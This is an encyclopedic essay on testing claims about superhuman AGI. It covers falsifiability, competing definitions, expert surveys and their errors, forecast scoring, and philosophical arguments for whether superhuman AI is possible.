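# Testing Claims About Superhuman Artificial General Intelligence: Expert Opinion and Formal Measures

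## What is being claimed, and what could show it true or false

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Superhuman AGI, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a general system that outperforms the best individual people or, on a stronger definition, large organisations. Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use a few years later. People have argued for decades over whether machines could reach general intelligence, and since 2023 they have also argued over whether some already have.

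Much of that argument rests on the opinions of prominent people. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, and Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, both said in September 2026 that AGI was here, and that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. That alone does not make them wrong. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher of science Popper (1959) distinguished how somebody comes by an idea from how others examine it afterwards, and held that the logic of knowledge deals only with the examination. A claim can therefore start as a hunch, but testing it requires knowing which observations would count for it and which against it. People use the same words to make several different claims about AGI, which makes this difficult.

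### Possible, forecast, or already here

A claim about superhuman AGI may be that it is possible in principle, that somebody will build it by a given date, or that it already exists. Evidence about one claim often has little bearing on the others. A working system would show that superhuman AGI is possible, but a proof that it is possible would not show when somebody will build it. Superhuman AGI could also still be possible if a predicted date passes without it or if this year's models fall short.

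To call superhuman AGI possible is to claim that some arrangement of hardware and software would produce it. Popper did not think claims of this form were scientific. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains why with the example of unicorns, since failing to see one in a particular place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. Another example from the same literature is the claim that some sequence of Latin couplets, recited in the right manner at the right time, makes the Devil appear. One successful recital would prove this claim, but no number of failures could refute it, since the reciter may have had the wrong couplets. Similarly, one working system would prove superhuman AGI possible, but fifty years of failed projects would not prove it impossible, because the next design might work.

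The claim that no machine can ever surpass people in general has the reverse structure. It resembles "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes and no quantity of white swans can prove. So until such a system exists, observation alone cannot settle the question for either side, and both have to argue from theory. Failures still count for something in the ordinary sense. If many well-funded attempts of many kinds had come to nothing, a person who reasons in probabilities ought to grow more doubtful. (Popper would have resisted even this, since he held that evidence never gives grounds for thinking a theory likely to be true.)

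Even a clear counterexample refutes a claim only if someone accepts it as one. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser writes that the AI field used to respond to every advance, from chess programs to chatbots, by moving the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart. Popper thought it legitimate to rescue a theory with an added hypothesis if that hypothesis led to a new prediction that could fail. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers saved Newton's laws by proposing an unseen planet, used that hypothesis to work out where to look, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted this with Marxists who, in his view, explained away their failed predictions and offered no new ones. By his standard, moving the boundary is fair if the new one comes with a test that some later machine could pass, but not if it only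 excludes the machine that has just passed the old test. People who believe a machine has reached AGI can also evade refutation by choosing the tasks after seeing what the model does well.

A date makes the claim easier to refute. "Superhuman AGI will exist by the end of 2030" can be shown false on a known day, provided the forecaster has fixed a resolution criterion, the rule that decides in advance what counts as the forecast coming true. But many forecasts also carry a probability, which removes much of this advantage. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, contains an example. The company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be “a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.” Suppose OpenAI's staff put the chance at 60%, helped the rival, and two years later nobody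 had AGI. That would not show their estimate was wrong, because they had left a 40% chance of this outcome.

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it can still favor one forecaster over another. If one person gave AGI a 90% chance and another gave it 10%, and no AGI appears, that outcome was nine times as likely on the second person's view. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so anyone can check them by counting how often it rained on the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Forecasts of the first AGI can't be checked this way, because it will arrive at most once.

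Whether AGI already exists depends on how AGI is defined, although this claim seems the easiest to test because there is a particular system to try out. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a definition “that cannot be failed cannot be passed”. On this account, definitions are not hypotheses and no result can refute them, but a definition must supply conditions under which competent evaluators could tell whether a given system qualifies.

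The exact wording of a definition of AGI affects what would count as evidence against a claim to have built it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that should manage "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Without "pretty much", one clear failure would disqualify a system. If a definition says "most", only many failures together would count against a system, and someone has to list the tasks and decide how to count them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects Hassabis's wording for a different reason, which is that it leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion and so is not really general. The paper also treats a definition that nobody can measure as hardly a definition at all.

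### Definitions that disagree about the same system

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase “AI systems that are generally smarter than humans”, which leaves out autonomy and paid work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less stress on AGI.

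In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a person instead of a labour market. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results, to divide intelligence into ten components worth 10% each. Three of them concern memory: working memory, storing long-term memories and retrieving them. The others are vision, hearing, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge, and reading and writing. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues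 say they are not measuring economic value, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The bar for ASI is far higher: it has to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. The paper gives the hypothetical example of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would have to beat them reliably and take perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is fixed at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without that limit, humans could in the extreme case match an ASI at anything by first building an ASI and then asking it.

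This is much more than other definitions require. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues adopt, compares the system with humans and does not mention organisations. A system that only matched human experts in all areas would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI under Genewein and colleagues' definitions.

These definitions can classify the same system differently. An AI might work unsupervised and do most paid jobs better than people do, yet be unable to store new long-term memories and rely on very long notes instead. It would be AGI under the Charter, but it could not score above 90% on the ten-component scale. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such workarounds would hold up on tasks needing weeks of accumulated context, so this exact system may never exist, but that is a prediction about engineering and not part of either definition. A system that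 only equals a well-educated adult on all ten components would be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, and presumably for Genewein and colleagues too. It could easily fail the Charter's test, because a well-educated adult does not outperform the people who hold most jobs, and a lot of paid work requires physical labor. Neither system would need to be close to ASI.

Aguilera Briones ran a similar test using published evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that the generative systems of the time were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Under a definition that counts task performance, the claim could pass if the tasks were chosen favourably. It could not pass under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which also refers to a well-educated adult but requires the whole profile of abilities, because the systems' profile had gaps. Under an economic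 definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing workers on a broad scale. The paper acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the test. The systems are also now old, but the definitions will disagree in the same way about any system with a sufficiently uneven profile.

Some of the confusion comes from conflating breadth of ability with level of ability. Musser notes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who emphasizes breadth, told him that AGI came with the mastery of language, and had already announced its arrival in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, still doesn't call today's far stronger models general, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would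 learn much better from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas also observes that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call artificial superintelligence (ASI). People who use the term differently can argue at length about AGI without disagreeing about any fact about a machine.

### Opinion and formal measure

Even if the parties agree on a definition, they still have to get from the evidence to a verdict. A claim is opinion-based when this step depends on somebody's judgement and another person cannot repeat it.

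One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post about a model from the AI company Anthropic, is a careful example. The writer first defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He then describes some hard jobs he gave the model. It turned a small USB keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. When he asked for a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to get the chosen one going. He concludes that this is "almost" AGI. A reader can look at the games and rerun the prompts, but can't reproduce how he weighed the results to reach "almost", or why he chose these jobs over others. A second expert could see the same results and conclude "yes" or "not remotely" without breaking any rule. The writer may well be right, but someone who doubts him has no procedure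 for checking his conclusion.

A formal measure is a stated rule that turns observations of a system into a number or a verdict without a fresh judgement each time. In principle, two people who otherwise disagree can apply it to the same observations and get the same answer, and if one of them dislikes the answer, they can object to a particular line of the rule. To tell how far a given measure meets this standard, it helps to ask what it measures, where judgement enters, and whether an opponent could agree in advance to accept its verdict.

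A measure may not track what its name suggests. Aguilera Briones objects that an economic test of AGI mixes capability with price, since a system can displace a worker because it is cheap and runs at scale, without matching that worker's cognition. Such a test may be exactly right for forecasting the effect on jobs, but it is an odd way to measure cognition.

Every measure depends on earlier judgements about the tasks, the weights, the threshold and the people who serve as the comparison. Even "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks and under what conditions. Such choices can greatly change the ten-component score, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their equal weights one of many possible configurations. Leaving out hearing and speed, on the view that a deaf or slow thinker can still be intelligent, raises GPT-5's score only from 57% to 60%. But scoring the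 system by its weakest component lowers it to 0%, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part. Because the same observations can produce such different scores, they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also leave the grading to people, who apply written descriptions and examples by hand, and accept that different graders may arrive at different scores, so their framework is only partly a formal measure. A reader who sees only the final number can't see any of these judgements. Aguilera Briones, drawing on the sociology of quantification, argues that people trust numbers whose underlying judgements they would dispute if anyone spelled them out.

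Arthur Eddington's eclipse observation of 1919 is the model for a test that both sides can accept in advance. Einstein's theory and Newton's gave different figures for how far the sun would shift the light of distant stars, so at least one of them had to be wrong, and supporters of either could have agreed on the measurement beforehand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this greatly impressed the young Popper. The equivalent for AGI would be a test that a believer and a sceptic both accept before anyone has seen the result.

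The ten-component score partly does this. In October 2025 its authors, who include Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the claims made for current AI, wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That is at least a forecast with a scale and a date. Other critics would not accept the score as a test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects the definition behind it, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. On that view, a machine that scored 100% would have shown only that it resembles an educated human.

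## The case for expert judgement, and its record

Believers and sceptics have not agreed in advance on a test for AGI, so people who need an answer now mostly ask AI researchers. There are good reasons to ask them, though the practice is easy to criticise.

### Why people ask experts

A researcher who has spent ten years training models knows things that no test score shows, such as which impressive results tend to fail outside the laboratory and which unsolved problems only need more money. Even the researcher may find some of this hard to put into words. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, are very critical of predictions about AI, but they accept that experts may have insights that their stated arguments don't fully capture. They also think relying on experts is nearly unavoidable. Someone who predicts AGI by extrapolating computer speed, for example,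 still has to judge that speed is the right thing to extrapolate.

Individual experts are often wrong, but a group can be more accurate than its members. If one researcher guesses ten years too early and another ten years too late, their average is exactly right. Averaging helps less when the experts' errors are correlated. Suppose each forecast's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average of n forecasts then has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With independent errors (ρ = 0), the average of 100 experts has a typical error one tenth the size of a single expert's. But if ρ is 0.25, the typical error never falls below half of a single expert's, however many experts are included. AI researchers read the same papers and use the same models, so their errors probably have a good deal in common.

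Governments and companies also can't wait for a better method. A government that delays regulating AI until researchers agree on a measure has in effect decided not to regulate for now, and that decision rests on a guess about how much time is left. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest large survey of AI researchers, similarly notes that the arrival date determines how long society has to solve the safety problems. The people who run these surveys claim fairly little for them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, calls researchers' predictions one piece of the puzzle and warns that experts in AI research may lack skill at forecasting.

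Armstrong and Sotala draw on psychological research showing that expert performance depends on the task. Experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and at problems they can break into parts, but badly at one-off tasks where they never learn whether they were right. Predicting the arrival of human-level AI is close to the worst case, since it happens at most once and most forecasters will get no feedback for decades. AI researchers may still know something about the date, but neither they nor anyone else has had a chance to find out which of their hunches to trust.

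Researchers can estimate when AGI will arrive much as project managers estimate other projects if it only needs money and hard work, but they mostly can't if it needs a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of something nobody would know how to date. A mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude published a proof in November 2026. A week earlier, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in TheZvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

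### Past predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also examined 257 predictions about AI, dating back to the 1950s, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each into a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that the paper counted as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away from the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 others. That distance is convenient for predictors because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to refute the prediction during their current careers. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which the predictor's lifespan could be estimated fell within five years of the expected death, so the data did not support another popular theory,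 that experts predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying.

The paper concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it seems, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A forecast for 2060 could not be among the failures, so the failures would lean towards short horizons however the predictors had reasoned.

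The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers at the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public dataset had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. It had a column for how each prediction was made, and one possible entry was "expert authority". This seems to have covered experts who gave their intuition without further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. The label applied to 62 predictions, the same number as the paper's experts. So the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups, depending on whether he gave reasons for a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

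Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions into four groups. AGI researchers placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, and other AI researchers did so in 27%. The figure was 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else, half of whose predictions were more than 75 years out. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The groups do seem to differ, but these figures don't show which is more accurate. After the correction, the 2012 study no longer supports the popular claim that experts are no better than amateurs at predicting when AI will arrive, though it doesn't show that they are better either. The corrected data still show wide disagreement among predictions and, less firmly, a tendency to place AI about two decades away.

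### Surveys with two dates for one event

People who choose to publish predictions may be unusually confident. A survey can avoid some of this bias by inviting everyone in a defined group. AI Impacts has done so four times, with people who had recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which 21% of the 1,634 invited researchers answered. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

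| Survey taken | Respondents | Machines do every task better | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The third column is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The last column is about "full automation of labor", which requires machines to meet the same standard in every occupation. Both questions are about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

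These are two wordings of nearly the same event. A job consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every job better and more cheaply no later than they can do every task better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They told only the people who got the task question to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question first had to predict when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that "occupation" makes people think of physical work more than "task" does, or that some respondents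 answered about adoption despite being told not to.

The combined forecasts rest on 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, so a few careless respondents can't explain the gap. If the two questions do describe one event, at least one of the dates is decades off, and averaging doesn't remove an error that respondents share.

Another change of wording also moved the date for tasks. Half the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first version and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average all the curves and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%. They weight the two versions equally because they don't know which is more accurate. Their headline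 year of 2047 therefore depends partly on that choice, and a survey that used only one version would have reported a quite different year. The confidence interval around the curve shrank between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, not because their predictions converged.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved one year earlier on average. Respondents expected most of these individual tasks within a decade, so those dates had less room to move. Still, respondents do not seem to have worked out their forecast for all tasks from their forecasts for individual ones.

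AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio reports that 10% of those invited replied, and that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies because these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used. The two wordings now give dates of 2042 and 2098, so the gap between them has narrowed to 56 years but is still far too large.

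Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller, more recent survey. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Its definition of AGI was much easier to meet: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

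Cybernews also asked whether present methods could produce AGI. Just over half, 52.4%, thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought present methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. The percentages correspond to 23 people who said AGI exists and 20 who said present methods suffice for it, so at least three people apparently believed AGI exists without being sure that present methods could produce it. The sample is small and the figures are rough, but the mismatch suggests that people may answer each question without checking that their answers are consistent.

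### Why the forecasts are hard to score

The combined forecast for occupations reaches its 50% date in 2116, when a respondent who was 40 in 2023 would be 133. Most of the forecasters will have retired even by the nearer dates.

The wording of expert claims often makes them less useful as evidence. R&D World reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described himself as “basically 70 to 80% there” on whether AGI has arrived. The figure could be a probability, a measure of progress, or the share of tasks that AI can do, and no later event could show it to be wrong. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had arrived, but he used a very modest definition: an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero.

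Careful surveys have this problem too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and tracks the accuracy of their forecasts, according to a Bloomberg article relayed by insider.gr. In *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Institute reported that its average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days and weeks. To score this forecast, someone would have to decide whether the novels were good enough, and what to do if only two of the three parts came true. A reader replied that the Institute had probably misreported what the experts' answers to this question meant. The abbreviation HLMI also has no fixed meaning. In the AI Impacts surveys, it stands for machines that do every task better and more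 cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

A survey's result also depends on who replies. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and later surveys of AI researchers often cite their result. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of their 170 respondents came from the list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, and this group was also the most likely to respond. If AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do, as Armstrong's corrected figures suggest, their share of the responses would have made the survey's forecast earlier.

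A more recent comparison shows how large the effect can be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The site recruited them mainly through its newsletter and on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. AI Impacts used almost the same definition at around the same time, and its corresponding year was 2042.

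Many of the best-informed people also have money at stake. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The heads may simply know more, since they see new models before anyone else. They also need investors. Gary Marcus, the critic of current AI, told an audience that society was betting “literally a trillion dollar” on AGI being close, according to R&D World, and somebody has to persuade people to place the bet. (Marcus has a long record of public doubt to defend, so he is hardly neutral himself.)

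In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was five to ten years away. In May 2026 he put it at around 2030, and he has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that progress with AI agents accounts for part of this shift. But he also acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That may be a good reason to speak urgently, but it means listeners can't tell how much his beliefs have changed.

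### Settling a forecast by vote or by list

A resolution criterion fixed in advance removes some of this vagueness. The answer to the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question depends on whether most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, while the public forecasting site Metaculus lists tasks that a system has to perform.

A vote keeps the advantages of expert judgement, since panellists can discount a test result if the questions were faulty or the system was trained narrowly to pass. But a forecast about the vote is partly a forecast about the panellists, who may change their definitions as machines improve. If they keep moving the boundary, as Musser describes, the vote could stay at "no" while systems get better every year. They could also come to accept a loose use of "AGI" that they would have rejected earlier. A majority vote also hides how divided the panellists are. In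 the Cybernews survey, it would have returned a "no", although more than a fifth of the respondents said AGI was already here.

A list is easier to check, and believers and sceptics can both accept it in advance. But its items are fixed when it is written, so a system might pass them all and still fail at ordinary things that nobody thought to include. One awkward item, perhaps a physical one, could also leave the question unresolved long after most people had stopped doubting. A forecaster with a single view of AI might therefore reasonably give very different dates for the two questions.

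Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a method that falls between expert judgement and a fixed list of tests. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, a system would first have to pass a wide set of tests covering the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Teams of people would then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system. If they found none, the system would count as AGI. The search makes the method less narrow than a fixed list, since the teams can try anything. But it still relies on judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a weak point and when the teams have searched enough.

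### Shane Legg's revision

Legg is a good case for studying what makes a forecast checkable because he has kept the same date for so long. He published a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 on his blog at the end of 2011 and repeated it in 2023, as IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* reports. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% for "minimal" AGI by 2028 and thought it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he moved his timeline forward, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports. Inc. Russia reports that he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, and describes the change alongside a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, not all of which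 have passed independent checks.

Moving from a probability of 50% to 65% raises the odds from 1:1 to 65:35, or about 1.86:1. By Bayes' rule, the new evidence should therefore be about 1.86 times as likely if AGI comes by 2028 as if it doesn't. That is a modest ratio, and other people could usefully argue about whether the evidence meets it. For example, mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check a formal proof step by step. Success there might be nearly as likely if AGI is still fifteen years off because models can't learn on the job. But outsiders can't have that argument unless Legg says which results changed his estimate and why.

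His earlier consistency is also harder to interpret than it seems, because an unchanged forecast can hide a large update. Suppose somebody in late 2011 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and spread that chance evenly over the 17 years. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026, only about 6 of those 50 percentage points remain, against 50 for a later arrival or none, so the chance of making the deadline should have dropped to about 11%. Legg surely did not spread his chance evenly, and the drop would be much smaller for a forecaster who put most of the chance near the end. But anyone who allowed some chance of an early arrival and still says 50% after fifteen years must have received encouraging news along the way.

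A neutral person could not score "AGI by 2028" without more detail. The deadline could be the start or the end of 2028. Reports of the revision say "AGI", but in September Legg was talking about "minimal" AGI, which he defines as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He thinks full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Somebody would also have to run his test, and because the search for weak points takes months, a system finished in the autumn of 2028 might not pass until 2029. It would also help to know in advance what would lower his 65% estimate. If a year of disappointing models could not lower it, other people would learn more from it about his confidence than about the models.

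The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates in a way that outsiders can follow more easily. It became known for a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, and in December 2025 it published a new model with much later dates. ＠IT's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports central dates of May 2031 for an AI that writes software almost autonomously and July 2034 for superintelligence. The earlier model relied heavily on AI speeding up its own development, and the new one adds limits on electricity, data centres and chips. A reader who thinks the group has exaggerated the chip shortage can change that assumption and see how the date changes. The forecast may still be badly wrong, because the assumptions can be poor even when they are clear. The ＠IT editor who discusses the new model says the original forecast struck him as close to fortune-telling.

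### Short-range questions and published reasoning

Defenders of expert forecasting can answer that most of these troubles come from asking about a distant, one-off event. If experts also predict things that will happen within a year, they get feedback and others can check their record. Epoch AI scored the AI Digest survey this way. Survey respondents had predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, along with the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

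| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

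This is a fairly good record, especially for FrontierMath, where the score had to rise twentyfold for the forecast to come true. However, OpenAI's o3 had already raised it to 24% by the time some people answered. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but later corrected the result upwards, which doubles the miss. The Cybench forecast was far too low, partly because some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores in hacking. The revenue forecast was also too low by nearly half, although the forecasters were probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group.

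Forecasters can score predictions on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better. Legg's 65% forecast will score 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it doesn't, while his old 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. The score rewards honesty because a person who believes the chance is p but announces q can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. An executive who exaggerates to impress investors will score worse on average, but that only matters if the executive cares about the score.

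Three such questions in the AI Digest survey were resolved. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models in cybersecurity, in autonomy, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score was 0.26, marginally worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category during the year. This can happen whenever a resolution criterion depends on a company's own documents.

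A bigger difficulty for defenders of expert judgement is that people with a good short-range forecasting record may not be good at forecasting AGI. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the second group's small advantage was not statistically significant. One year of scores could not show which group was right about AGI. People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI, because they disagree about how relevant the benchmarks are to it. More years of scores would help identify forecasters who are poor at everything, but might never settle that disagreement.

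Published reasoning helps more there, because it lets other people find the step they reject without waiting for the outcome. It can also remain useful for decades. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) could re-examine the claims of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, and Hubert Dreyfus's later criticism of AI because both had left arguments to examine. Studies of forecasters are also easier to check when their data is public. Grace found the mistake in the 2012 comparison because Armstrong and Sotala had put their spreadsheet online.

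## Arguments that superhuman AI must be possible, or cannot be

An argument is easiest to check when its author states each premise separately, because critics can then point to any that is wrong. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued this way about whether superhuman AI is possible, and on one view only such arguments could settle the question before a superhuman system exists. A poll shows only what researchers believe, and the failure of today's machines can't show that every later one will fail. If all the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion.

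### From the brain to a machine

The simplest argument for possibility starts from a system that everybody agrees is intelligent.

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can compute what any physical system does, as accurately as the purpose requires. (disputed)
3. A computer that reproduced what a brain does could do the same intellectual work.
4. So a computer could do the intellectual work of a person.

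Even Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, both harsh philosophical critics of AI, agreed that simulating a brain is possible in theory. Searle doubted that the simulation would have a mind, but a machine may not need a mind in his sense to outperform people at physics. Those who reject the conclusion mostly reject premise 2, because they think either that the brain relies on processes no computer can reproduce or that nobody could ever write down the mathematics describing it.

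The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, since "could" puts no limit on time or memory. In 2005, a simulation with about as many simplified neurons as a human brain took 50 days on 27 processors to cover one second of activity, which is over four million times slower than real time. Computers have improved greatly since then, but the example shows that something possible can be far from practical. The argument also covers only human-level AI, so it needs a further step to show that superhuman AI is possible.

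### Extending the method that worked

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this idea into an explicit argument. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

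1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after. (disputed)
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each line of the argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing gets in the way. Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem for the argument was that human life might end before anyone built such a machine. That would defeat the forecast but not show that AI++ was impossible. The qualification makes the forecast hard to refute, since a defender can always look for a defeater if the forecast fails. When Chalmers gave the argument as a talk in 2009, the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he refused to define any of its three terms.

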